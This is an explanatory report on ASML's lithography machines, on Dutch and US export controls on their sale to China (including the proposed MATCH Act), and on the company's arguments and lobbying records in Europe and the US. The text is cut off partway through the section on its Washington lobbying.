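# ASML's position and lobbying on Dutch and US export controls on chipmaking machines for China

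## The machines and the rules that govern their sale to China

ASML, a Dutch company based in Veldhoven and listed on the Amsterdam and Nasdaq exchanges, builds lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers during chipmaking. The fineness of the print largely determines how advanced the chip can be. No other company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026).

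Since 2019 the Dutch and US governments have narrowed the range of machines that ASML may ship to Chinese customers. Both want to keep China from making advanced chips, but they have not always agreed on which machines to restrict. Much of the dispute is over which government gets to decide.

### EUV and immersion DUV

A lithography machine projects the image of a mask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern, onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The smallest feature it can print follows roughly from a formula that optical engineers call the Rayleigh criterion:

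smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k₁ stands for everything else in the process, and for a single exposure it cannot fall below 0.25. Finer lines therefore require a wider aperture or light of a shorter wavelength.

Immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet) machines use laser light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and keep a thin film of water between the last lens and the wafer. The water raises the numerical aperture to 1.35, while a dry machine cannot reach 1. EUV (extreme ultraviolet) machines instead shorten the wavelength to 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so an EUV machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors. In one exposure, an immersion machine prints lines about 38 nanometres wide and a standard EUV machine about 13.

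Governments have restricted some immersion machines as well as EUV, because a factory can split a dense pattern into two or more immersion exposures and print finer lines than one exposure allows. This is slow and costly, and it works only if each exposure lands almost exactly on the one before. Engineers call the remaining error overlay, and regulators have used it to sort the immersion machines. ASML's TWINSCAN NXT:2000i and its successors, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, have an overlay error of 1.5 nanometres or less. The older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i are somewhat less exact. ASML calls the newer group "critical" immersion and the older one "mid critical". The older models are good enough for making mature chips, the less dense kind that goes into cars and appliances.

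ASML attracts so much of this attention because of its market position. A control on a machine does little if the buyer can get the same machine elsewhere. ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, and its only competitor in immersion DUV is Nikon, a Japanese company with a smaller role, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Lawmakers Unveil MATCH Act to Curb China’s Access to Chipmaking Tools*. The Dutch and Japanese governments, both US allies, can therefore cut off nearly the whole supply. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* uses the word "chokepoint" for equipment that adversaries cannot make themselves, and gives immersion machines as its example.

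### Dutch and US rules from 2019 to 2025

Export controls applied to EUV machines first. Shipping an EUV machine to a given customer requires an export licence from the Dutch government, which has never granted a licence for China. ASML dated the restriction to 2019 in its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023).

On 8 March 2023, the Dutch government announced that it would also control the "most advanced" immersion machines. ASML did not yet have the exact definition, but in a statement that day it interpreted the phrase to mean the NXT:2000i and later models. The regulation that the government published on 30 June confirmed this reading. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) explained that from 1 September 2023 the company would need a Dutch licence for every shipment of those models, and that the government would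 decide case by case. The NXT:1970i and 1980i stayed free of Dutch control.

The US government also wanted to control sales of mid-critical immersion machines to advanced factories, but jurisdiction was a problem because the machines are Dutch and ship from the Netherlands. Under the de minimis rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, normally claims authority over a foreign-made item bound for China only if controlled US content makes up more than 25% of its value. On 17 October 2023 BIS lowered that share to zero for mid-critical immersion machines destined for advanced chip production, so any controlled US part was enough. ASML's *Statement regarding US government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) initially interpreted the rule as applying to a limited number of advanced factories in China.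 After talks with US officials, ASML confirmed this interpretation in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024).

The result was odd. From mid-November 2023 an NXT:1980i for an advanced Chinese factory needed a licence from Washington and none from The Hague.

The January 2024 statement also reported that the Dutch government had withdrawn part of its licence for 2023 shipments of the newer NXT:2050i and 2100i, which affected a small number of Chinese customers. The government could therefore withdraw a licence before the machine shipped.

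BIS's zero threshold does not apply if the country of export has the machine on its own control list, so allies could take back the decision on the older machines. The Dutch government did this on 7 September 2024, when it extended its licence requirement to the NXT:1970i and 1980i. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) cites the US provision, section 734.4(a)(3), and explains that the company would now apply to the Dutch government rather than the US one. ASML called this a technical change, which was true for factories already under US controls. But the Dutch requirement applies whatever the buyer makes with the machine, so a Chinese producer of mature chips that had needed no licence for an NXT:1980i now needed a Dutch one. Spare parts and software updates for machines already in China also came under Dutch licensing that month, according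 to Teng, in *ASML sticks to guidance despite new US curbs on China's tech advancement*.

In January 2025, the Dutch government announced that it would extend its list again, requiring a licence for certain measuring and inspection equipment from 1 April. The extension did not change how the rules distinguished between immersion models.

### The US rule of 2 December 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had meanwhile concluded that Chinese companies of concern were still buying foreign machines that depended on US technology. In response, it issued *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which centres on two new foreign direct product rules. Under such rules, BIS claims authority over goods made abroad because they were made with US technology, software or tools.

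The equipment rule covers the most advanced classes of chipmaking machine when the exporter knows that the machine is going to China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Footnote 5 rule covers a wider range of machines, but only when organisations marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List take part in the deal. The Entity List is the US register of organisations to which exports need a special licence. BIS added 140 names to it on the same day. The law firm Covington counted only 16 organisations with the Footnote 5 mark, including affiliates of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.

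Under both rules, a machine can qualify by being the direct product of US technology or software, by being made in a factory whose key equipment is such a product, or by containing a component from such a factory. The last test, which Covington describes as a new approach, matters most for ASML because lithography machines contain many chips. BIS presumes that the maker of any chip anywhere used at least one US tool, so a machine with even one chip raises what BIS calls a red flag, which the exporter has to resolve before shipping. BIS also set the de minimis share at zero for machines in these classes that contain a US-made chip and are bound for the same destinations or organisations.

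Without an exemption, this would have put nearly all the advanced equipment ASML sells to China under US licensing. Under the equipment rule, a company needs no US licence to export from a country on a list that BIS attached to its regulations (supplement no. 4 to part 742), provided that neither the company nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or an embargoed country. The Netherlands is on the list. A company in an unlisted country is also exempt if that country has equivalent controls. The Footnote 5 rule also exempts most exports from listed countries.

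Teng reported that the Commerce Department had put ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron on an exemption list, but the legal text bases the exemption on country and route rather than on company. BIS moved the mid-critical immersion machines into a new category, 3B993, which the exemption covers less fully. A Dutch-owned company needs a US licence to ship a 3B993 machine to a Footnote 5 organisation from a country outside A:5, the BIS group of close US partners. It also needs one to transfer such a machine between users inside China. Moving a machine from a Chinese warehouse to the factory that ordered it does not count as a transfer.

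The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the exemption by noting that the listed governments belong to multilateral export-control regimes and have the authority to control the important machines themselves. Teng quotes the Commerce Secretary as saying, more bluntly, "We need our allies on board with our controls". The US left the decision to the Dutch government but made clear that it wanted Dutch support for its controls.

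ASML told investors that it expected no direct material effect, but warned that exports of immersion machines to the listed Chinese sites could also be affected if the Dutch authorities made a similar security assessment. The Dutch government could block exports to a site without a new law, because ASML already needs a Dutch licence for each of the five models and the government can refuse each application separately.

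### The MATCH Act

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would take most of that discretion away. Senators Pete Ricketts, Andy Kim, Jim Risch and Chuck Schumer, two Republicans and two Democrats, introduced it on 13 April 2026. The bill combines a control on machines with a control on factories.

The bill's control on machines covers all immersion DUV models, including old ones. A seller would need a licence to send one anywhere in China, and the policy would be to refuse it. The only exception is for factories that exist when the bill becomes law and that a company not from China or another country of concern continues to own and run. The same control applies to servicing, which is defined broadly to include repairs, software updates, training and troubleshooting, whether on site or remote.

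The control on factories covers any Chinese-owned plant that makes advanced chips, and every plant of five named companies: SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. It also covers Chinese makers of chip equipment, as well as affiliates and joint-venture partners. Exporters could send these sites almost nothing, because the bill defines an "applicable item" as anything that is or can be made subject to US export rules, including a foreign machine with a trace of US content. The named companies' plants are covered whatever they produce, so a Hua Hong line for mature car chips would lose its supplies along with SMIC's most advanced line.

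Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch foreign trade minister, told parliament in November that the bill could leave ASML unable to do business in China, Quell reported. The Senate text would not do that by itself, because its mandatory list omits dry DUV machines for Chinese companies outside the control on factories, and foreign-owned plants keep their access. But US agencies would have to add any equipment to the list unless China can make it to a comparable standard and in volumes that meet 75% of demand. That might well include dry lithography machines, so Sjoerdsma's fear has some basis in the text.

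Allies would get 150 days from enactment to adopt controls with the same practical effect. If a country did not, the Commerce Department would have to claim jurisdiction over its machines, either directly or by restricting the components they depend on. Component restrictions would be serious for ASML, which gets its light sources from its subsidiary in San Diego. US agencies could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, for an ally that was taking concrete steps. Commerce could lift its controls after the ally acted, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its own.

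A U.S. House version, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), was more lenient on some of these points. Its sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, gave allies 240 days with one possible 60-day extension, replaced the flat policy of refusal with a presumption of denial, and had the act expire after five years. He also named deep ultraviolet light sources among the components for US agencies to review. Sponsors revised the bill further that spring, but the immersion limits, the 150 days and the five company names survived, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, which identifies the shift of authority from the executive branch to Congress as the biggest change. A US administration can bargain with The Hague over timing and scope under the existing rules, but the act would give it a deadline to enforce.

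The MATCH Act's route into law is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers moved in July 2026 to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the defence bill, including the MATCH Act. The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee had passed a version by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

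On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval the measures needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them. It also described a compromise under which ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing an outright ban. The 150-day period remained. The value of the compromise depends on how readily BIS would grant that permission, which only the final wording can settle. On 5 December, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reported that Congress was aiming for a final vote before its year-end recess. The Dutch government was still campaigning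 against the bill, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami that month, according to Xinhua's *Le PM néerlandais critique le projet américain de nouvelles restrictions* (2026).

### One order under four sets of rules

Suppose a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips orders an NXT:1980i, to be shipped directly from the Netherlands. The factory belongs to one of the SMIC affiliates that received a Footnote 5 designation in December 2024.

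In early 2024, BIS decides whether ASML can ship this model to the factory. The Dutch licence requirement starts at the NXT:2000i and does not cover it, but the US zero threshold of October 2023 does, because the factory makes advanced chips. If the factory made only mature chips, ASML could ship the machine without asking either government, as long as its US content stayed below the ordinary 25% threshold.

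By October 2024, it was up to the Dutch government whether ASML could sell the NXT:1980i to China. The machine was on the Dutch control list, and an exception in BIS's own rules exempted it from needing a US licence. ASML therefore had to apply for a Dutch licence, even if the machine was going to a factory that made mature chips.

After December 2024 the Dutch government still decides whether to allow the sale, but the legal basis is different. BIS now claims authority over the machine because it contains chips and the buyer carries the Footnote 5 mark, but it waives the licence requirement because the machine ships from a listed country. If ASML shipped the same machine from a warehouse in a country outside the A:5 group, it would also need US permission. The Dutch government knows that Washington regards this buyer as a security risk and may refuse the sale on the same grounds, but US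 rules do not prevent it from approving the sale.

The Senate version of the MATCH Act would bar the order on two separate grounds, because the machine is an immersion model and the buyer belongs to SMIC. For up to 150 days after enactment, the Dutch government could still license the shipment under its existing rules. After that, the Dutch government would reject the order if it had adopted a policy of refusal, and BIS would reject it if not.

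## What Wennink and Fouquet have argued, and what their critics reply

ASML complies with the export rules and accepts that its most advanced machines should stay out of China, but it opposes extending the limits to older ones. Chief executive Christophe Fouquet has always clearly distinguished obeying the rules from opposing excessive ones, according to Caixin's *【商圈】物理学家傅恪礼带领阿斯麦走向巅峰 游走光刻机地缘裂谷成最大挑战* (2026), a Chinese business profile. At an event held by the US news company Semafor in November 2026, Fouquet said governments need export controls to protect very advanced technology, but should not leave a country so hopeless that it doubles or triples its own development effort. The remarks appear in 观察者网's *阿斯麦CEO耍心机* (2026), a Chinese news report.

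Peter Wennink, who retired as chief executive in April 2024 after a decade, took a milder tone while in office. In January 2023, as the Dutch and US governments negotiated over immersion machines, he said ASML had no seat at the talks because they were "geopolitical, not geobusiness". He said the company's role was to help people understand how the industry works, Meyer (2023) reported in *Pivotal chipmaking player ASML is about to help the U.S*. Fouquet questioned US motives in public within five months of taking over. In March 2025 he told the Economist that Europe "shouldn't be dictated by anyone else", van Gerven (2025) reported in *ASML boss calls for European pushback against US*. Van Gerven considers Fouquet more outspoken than Wennink.

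The arguments changed less. Wennink had already warned in 2023 that a cutoff would push China to build its own machines, and Fouquet later made this his main argument against the MATCH Act.

### Supplies of ordinary chips

Wennink also warned in January 2023 that a broad ban on DUV machines could hurt buyers of chips from Chinese factories by disrupting supplies for PCs, cars, smartphones and energy infrastructure. Fouquet went further in a July 2024 interview with the German newspaper Handelsblatt. He said demand for mature chips was rising, but thin margins discouraged chipmakers from expanding, and Europe could not make even half of what it needed. Lim (2024) quotes his conclusion in *China is still a decade behind the U.S. in chip technology*: "There is no point in stopping someone from producing something you need."

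The MATCH Act's sponsors see that dependence as the danger. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner, says Chinese mature chips are already in US weapons systems, intelligence platforms and critical infrastructure. It compares China's chip subsidies with the subsidies that won China the markets for solar panels and car batteries.

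Fouquet partly agrees. In the Handelsblatt interview he compared chips to Russian gas, for which Europe had learned to seek alternatives, and said that governments worried about China should build their own factories. He wants the factories built before any ban on machine exports, while the bill's sponsors would stop the exports first and expect the factories to follow. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House China committee and co-sponsors the bill, said it would ensure that the industry's next decade of growth "happens in the United States and allied countries, not China".

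No government has yet tested Wennink's prediction, because the controls so far have still let Chinese makers of mature chips buy older machines. The MATCH Act would test it while chip supply is tight. In May 2026 Fouquet told Reuters to expect "sporadic bottlenecks throughout the supply chain", according to Global Times' *ASML CEO says tighter curbs to push China toward creating competing tools* (2026). Chinese chip exports doubled in value in the first eight months of 2026, but foreign buyers got only about 4% more chips because the average price nearly doubled, according to figures in Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026).

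A ban on new machines would slow the growth of Chinese chip supply, while a ban on servicing could also cut the output of lines that already make car chips. Wennink's warning therefore applies more strongly to the bill's servicing ban.

### Security or trade

On 4 September 2024, Fouquet told an investor conference in New York that the US campaign had become more "economically motivated" over time and that it was "getting harder and harder" to argue that the restrictions were about national security, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. In July 2024, Wennink told Dutch radio after his retirement that the debate rested on "ideology" instead of facts, numbers or data. He also said that officials in Washington had considered him a friend of China, although he had complained to senior Chinese politicians about the protection of ASML's intellectual property, Lim reported.

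The bill's sponsors are open about their economic aims. Senator Pete Ricketts said that the present rules, which bind US toolmakers more tightly than foreign ones, put "American companies last". Representative John Mannion linked the bill to US plans to lead in memory chips, a business where two of the five Chinese companies named in the bill compete. The sponsors answer Fouquet that fair competition and security require the same thing. If US companies stop selling and foreign ones do not, the US loses the business and China still gets the equipment. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, made this point when he endorsed the bill.

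Fouquet's charge is also weaker for lithography than for other equipment. No US toolmaker would take over ASML's immersion orders, because the large US toolmakers sell etching, deposition and inspection machines, and ASML's rivals in lithography are Japanese. US chipmakers could still gain from weaker Chinese competitors, but that commercial motive is less direct than the one Fouquet implied, and ASML has an obvious commercial motive of its own.

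By November 2026 Fouquet was making the point more diplomatically. At the Semafor event, where he appeared with Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, he argued that controls should come out of a long-term strategic discussion. He said governments should not adjust them to deal with an immediate problem or to help one company sell more. He also said that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had called the existing controls basically sufficient, as 王 (2026) reported in *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转*.

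### AI chips from older machines

The main security argument for controlling older machines is that immersion DUV can make AI chips. Kim argued in *Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Andy Kim, 2026) that controlling advanced chips is not enough and that the US must also deny China "the means to produce these technologies itself". In the same release, Ricketts called the current controls a "patchwork of entity-based restrictions that Beijing easily bypasses using front companies".

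The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party had laid the groundwork in 2025 by investigating the five largest toolmakers, including ASML. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, its report, found that ASML sold most of its immersion machines to China in 2024, and that five Chinese chip companies on US restriction lists were among every toolmaker's top customers between 2022 and 2024. The committee did not accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law. It objected that controls on named companies let other Chinese companies buy the same machines, and it recommended controlling sales of older immersion models to all buyers in China.

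In April 2026, Moolenaar applied the argument to a particular machine in a letter to Secretary of State Marco Rubio. ASML planned to start shipping the NXT:1965i, which is not among the five immersion models named in its statements on Dutch licensing, to China by the end of the year. "ASML is exploiting a crucial loophole," Moolenaar wrote, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026). He warned that the shipments would "materially accelerate" China's production of AI chips and asked that the Dutch government treat the machine at least as strictly as the more capable NXT:1980i. He also credited the EUV ban with keeping China at least seven years behind, which fits ASML's view that the EUV control matters most.

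The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that supports tighter controls, estimates in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) that Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion machines from ASML in 2024. A 7-nanometre chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, and a factory without EUV must repeat about a dozen of the most critical ones two to four times. The institute calculates that, even with this repetition, the 90 machines could process several million wafers. Huawei wants 1.6 million AI dies, the individual chips cut from a wafer, in 2026.

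In October 2024 Fouquet said that much of China's focus was on mainstream chips and that this was "very different from AI", according to the South China Morning Post's *ASML CEO sees US pressure building for more China semiconductor restrictions*. He has since conceded that immersion machines can make AI chips, but says the method needs extra steps and gives low yields, meaning few of the chips on each wafer work.

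TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) supports him on yields. The firm took apart a Huawei phone processor that SMIC had made with DUV machines on its newest process. It concluded that the process works for phones but will not be viable for data-centre AI chips, which are much larger. Size matters because one defect can ruin a die. If defects fall at random,

share of working dies = e^(−defects per unit area × die area)

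A process that produces 70% working phone chips would then produce only about 12% working dies at six times the area.

Fouquet's reply is a good reason to expect Chinese AI chips to be expensive, but a weaker reason to expect few of them if Beijing is willing to pay. A standard wafer has room for about 60 very large dies, so a 12% yield gives seven good ones, and Huawei's 1.6 million would take about 230,000 wafers. The American Enterprise Institute's capacity estimate is high because it assumes that each machine runs every hour of the year, but a tenth of that capacity could still be enough. However, the institute also puts China's present output at 1–2% of the capacity of the US-led chip industry and identifies memory and packaging as further bottlenecks.

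### Whether a cutoff speeds up China's own machines

In May 2026, Fouquet argued that export controls would backfire by pushing China to build its own machines. He told Reuters to imagine being in a desert with no more access to food, and asked, "how long does it take you to make your own garden?" He added that the DUV machines ASML sells to China use technology from 2015, "eight generations" of chips ago. He repeated the warning in September and November. According to Zhang, finance chief Roger Dassen told reporters in October that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology. Dutch prime minister Rob Jetten has made the same argument.

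The House committee's best reply is that China was already planning its own machines four years before the first restriction on EUV. In 2015 a Chinese state advisory committee drew up a roadmap with targets for domestic immersion machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. The House committee also estimates that China's main state chip fund has raised about $100 billion over three rounds since 2014. It concludes that steep limits on sales would not change Beijing's goals, and that Chinese toolmakers may already have as much money as they can use.

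Some Chinese commentators agree. Liu Gang, an economist at a Chinese AI strategy institute, told Global Times that China would reach its goal "with or without external blockades".

But controls can speed up a programme without changing its goal, because they give Chinese toolmakers customers. A chipmaker that can buy from ASML has little reason to put up with an unreliable domestic machine while its maker learns, but one that expects a ban has a strong reason to do so. This supports Fouquet's argument better than his desert analogy does, and the committee's points about state money do not address it.

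In July 2026 there was a Chinese machine to judge these arguments by. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun to manufacture immersion machines and planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML's shares fell by more than 8% at one point on the news. Reuters identified the company as Aishengna in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), carried by The Straits Times. The first customers are to include SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT, three of the companies that the MATCH Act names.

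Reuters' source said Aishengna's machines still need testing and remain far behind ASML's. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, said building such a machine is much easier than running it profitably around the clock for a year, according to Liu (2026), in *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say*. Even the planned 20 machines would be fewer than a quarter of the number Chinese companies bought from ASML in 2024. A handful of machines in testing is also consistent with the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published a month before the news. It used ASML's history to estimate that China would make immersion machines on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s and EUV machines in the late 2030s.

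Earlier reports also give reason for caution. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes China's 7-nanometre chips to ASML machines that Chinese companies had stockpiled, not to domestic machines. Tom's Hardware noted that no primary source ever confirmed 2025 claims that Huawei was about to produce EUV machines.

Both sides can find support in Aishengna's history. Its state owners founded it in August 2023, after the Dutch immersion controls were published but before they took effect, and it absorbed teams from two existing lithography companies. This looks like a response to the controls, but one of those companies, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, had been working on lithography long before them. Production also began about a year later than the target in China's 2015 roadmap, so even if the controls sped China up, they did not put it ahead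 of the schedule it had set before the controls. That schedule may have been unrealistic, though, in which case the pressure could still have saved years. The evidence shows that China intended to build these machines anyway, but not how much sooner it built them because of the controls.

EUV is a longer test, because China has had no legal access to the machines since 2019. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype, still years from production. The complete ban did not prevent a rival programme, but it has kept China without a usable EUV machine for seven years. ASML accepts that ban, so to oppose a similar one on immersion machines, it needs to show either that China would replace them much faster, which is plausible because they are simpler, or that the ban would achieve less.

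At the New York conference in 2024, Fouquet said the existing restrictions were slowing China's progress in chipmaking. This does not contradict his argument, because controls could slow Chinese chip production now and strengthen Chinese toolmakers later. But a US official who thinks the next few years will decide the AI race might gladly accept that tradeoff.

### Keeping China a generation behind

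Fouquet aimed his argument at such officials at the Semafor event in November 2026. He argued that selling older machines to China preserves a useful gap, because Chinese factories keep relying on Western equipment and have less reason to develop their own. As evidence, he said ASML had held close to 100% of the Chinese market for almost 30 years.

Fouquet did not define the market. The House committee estimates ASML's worldwide share of lithography at about 83%, and the American Enterprise Institute puts its share of immersion shipments at 90%, so a figure near 100% for China is high but possible for the more advanced machines. The figure shows that Chinese chipmakers prefer ASML when they can buy from it. But for most of those 30 years, they had little reason to fear losing access. After seven years of tightening controls, they might want a domestic supplier even if Congress dropped the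 pending US bill.

Fouquet also measures the gap in machine generations, while his critics look at the chips China can get. If Huawei can get competitive AI chips from older machines, even at high cost, a gap of several machine generations offers less protection than it appears to. The House committee also values China's dependence, but as a deterrent that the US and its allies would lose if China became self-sufficient, and it wants to use that leverage before it disappears.

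Helberg agreed with part of Fouquet's reasoning. He said the US needs its technology to be widely used as well as advanced, but warned that exporting more AI chips could help other countries catch up in AI models. In China, a 观察者网 headline presented Fouquet's public remarks as a scheme to keep the country from innovating.

Fouquet makes a related case for servicing. He argues that ASML knows a machine's condition while it maintains it, and that if ASML left, someone else would immediately take over under another brand. He claimed that this had already happened with other toolmakers' equipment and that the factories had kept running. The American Enterprise Institute, by contrast, states that the machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, often from ASML, and that without a ban on servicing China could keep them running indefinitely. Fouquet named no companies or factories,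 so his claim is hard to check. The claim also weakens his case for dependence, because a factory that can immediately replace ASML's engineers does not depend on them very much.

### The suspected EUV machine

In June 2026 the US government questioned whether ASML had kept to the ban on shipping EUV machines to China, the one export limit the company fully accepts. Bloomberg reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told senior ASML executives in a series of meetings that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating there. ASML said it "has never shipped an EUV machine to China" and denied having shipped any part specially designed for one (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*).

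ASML also argued that nobody could have moved an EUV machine to China unnoticed. Each one is about the size of a school bus and weighs around 180 tonnes. ASML makes few of them, and they need constant servicing. This argument is more persuasive than the denial alone because it also addresses the possibility that a customer passed a machine on. It is consistent with Fouquet's later claim about third-party servicing of older machines if EUV machines are as much harder to maintain as ASML suggests.

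US officials told Bloomberg anonymously that they had indications ASML had acted in bad faith, including by exporting EUV-related equipment. They declined to provide evidence, saying it was sensitive, and the Commerce Department did not answer Bloomberg's question about whether it had proof. The US had raised similar suspicions before without publishing evidence. China's own prototype could also explain signs of EUV work there, but the officials have not disclosed what they saw.

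## How ASML lobbies in Brussels, The Hague, Berlin and Washington

Bloomberg revealed Lutnick's talks with ASML about the suspected EUV machine. Most of the company's contacts with governments are recorded in less detail, in sources such as lobbying registers and redacted minutes. These records show ASML lobbying in Europe and the US, but only the US filings show it trying to influence a specific export-control measure.

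### Brussels

ASML has an entry in the EU Transparency Register, a public database where organisations that lobby EU institutions declare their spending, their staff and the subjects they lobby on. By October 2023, the entry listed 21 meetings with the European Commission since January 2020, about one every two months, according to *Meetings with ASML* (Fanta, 2023), a document request published online with the Commission's replies. Many of the meetings involved Thierry Breton, then the internal market commissioner, or his staff.

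Fanta, a journalist at the investigative outlet Follow the Money, asked four EU authorities for all minutes, emails and position papers since 2020 to find out what ASML and the Commission had discussed. The Commission's industry department released a redacted introduction to ASML but withheld its meeting minutes, citing commercial interests. Fanta appealed, arguing that the Commission had to check whether disclosure would actually harm the company. The Commission took until April 2024 to decide the appeal.

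The Commission's central secretariat released more in response to Fanta's parallel request. The files include notes of meetings in June and October 2022, a report on a May 2022 meeting with the staff of Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, and minutes from 5 September 2023. Export controls do not appear in any of the file names. The closest is a 2021 request from ASML for a meeting on the EU trade agenda and "strategic autonomy", the EU's term for depending less on other powers. The September 2023 minutes date from four days after the Dutch licence requirement for newer immersion machines took effect. Export controls could easily have come up, but the date is not evidence that they did.

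ASML may have spent little time on export controls in Brussels because national governments decide on licences. *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, a paper from IEP@BU, a policy institute at Bocconi University in Milan, adds that the Dutch government could not expect much EU support when the US first pressed it. The largest member states were more worried about what US subsidies would do to their car industries.

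ASML's lobbyists have been more direct in public. At a Brussels event, Wouter Baljon, the company's top EU lobbyist, criticised US policy as "all about curtailing the ability of China to make industrial progress". He also said the EU was not in the "Champions League" of economic security, placing it below the US, China and Japan, according to Bermingham's *European Union not in 'Champions League' of economic security, ASML rep says*.

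Frank Heemskerk, ASML's head of public affairs, complained in October 2025 about the company's access to EU leaders. The earlier meeting count suggests that ASML had good access under Breton, who left the Commission in 2024, but it cannot show whether Heemskerk was right about 2025. In May 2026 Fouquet tried a more public approach, co-signing an opinion piece with other European technology companies, which ASML published on its website. In it, they praised the Commission's first steps on competitiveness and asked for faster execution.

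### What ASML reports spending

ASML publishes a *Global Advocacy Report* with a table of "contributions and other spending". The total rose from about €1.04 million in 2023 to €1.2 million in 2024 and €1.77 million in 2025. Most of the money went on membership fees for industry associations, and one of them, the Dutch employers' federation VNO-NCW, accounts for the whole increase.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
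|---|---|---|---|
| VNO-NCW | €250,000 | €487,000 | €1,071,557 |
| Everything else | €786,000 | €713,000 | €700,000 |
| Total | €1,036,000 | €1,200,000 | €1,771,557 |

The table does not show that the rising total reflects a growing campaign against export controls. ASML describes VNO-NCW's work as promoting a good business environment and investment climate in the Netherlands, and gives no reason for the larger payments. ASML's fee to the US Semiconductor Industry Association, which works with Congress, fell from €110,000 in 2024 to €60,000 in 2025.

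An industry association may not share ASML's view of the controls. SEMI, the global industry body to which ASML paid €103,000 in 2025, also represents US toolmakers, which could gain from controls that restrict foreign competitors as tightly as they restrict US companies.

One payment looks more like spending on a lobbying campaign. In 2023 ASML paid a US firm called Resolute €155,000 for advice on media relations, events and contacts with Washington think tanks. The Dutch and US governments first restricted immersion machines that year, but the table does not link the work to any policy, and ASML reported no payments to Resolute in the next two years.

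The table's totals are exact sums of the listed payments, which also exclude the salaries of ASML's own lobbyists and fees for the firms that lobby Congress for it. The report does not mention export controls. The closest it comes is a 2025 objective to "enhance global market access" for ASML's technology.

### Berlin

Germany's lobbying register gives some idea of how much the table omits. ASML's German subsidiary declared spending €410,001 to €420,000 on lobbying in 2025, with the equivalent of two full-time staff, according to the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026). The advocacy report's only German payment for that year is a €40,000 fee to ZVEI, an electronics industry association. Even if the German declaration includes that fee, the declared spending and the report's payments together come to more than €2.1 million, not counting any salaries in Brussels, The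 Hague or Washington.

The entry lists seven people who lobby for the company, including Fouquet, Heemskerk and finance chief Roger Dassen. Their combined lobbying time equals two full-time jobs, so most of them presumably spend little of their time lobbying.

The subsidiary says it talks with the chancellor's office, ministries and members of parliament about the chip supply chain, the economic and geopolitical importance of chipmaking, and the legal requirements for an industrial company that wants to expand. Its eight declared fields include industrial policy, research and labour law, but not foreign trade or export control, and it reports no lobbying on any specific law.

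The word "geopolitical" could cover talks about China. The form asks about changes to laws and regulations, and ASML might not think a talk with German officials about a US bill belonged there. But the lobbying ASML declares in Berlin is about explaining the company and looking after its factories.

### Washington

US lobbyists must name the bills they work on, so the US record is much more specific. ASML's US subsidiary signed its *Lobbying Report* (2026) on 17 April 2026, four days after senators introduced their version of the MATCH Act. The report lists the House version, H.R. 8170, under trade, manufacturing and science.

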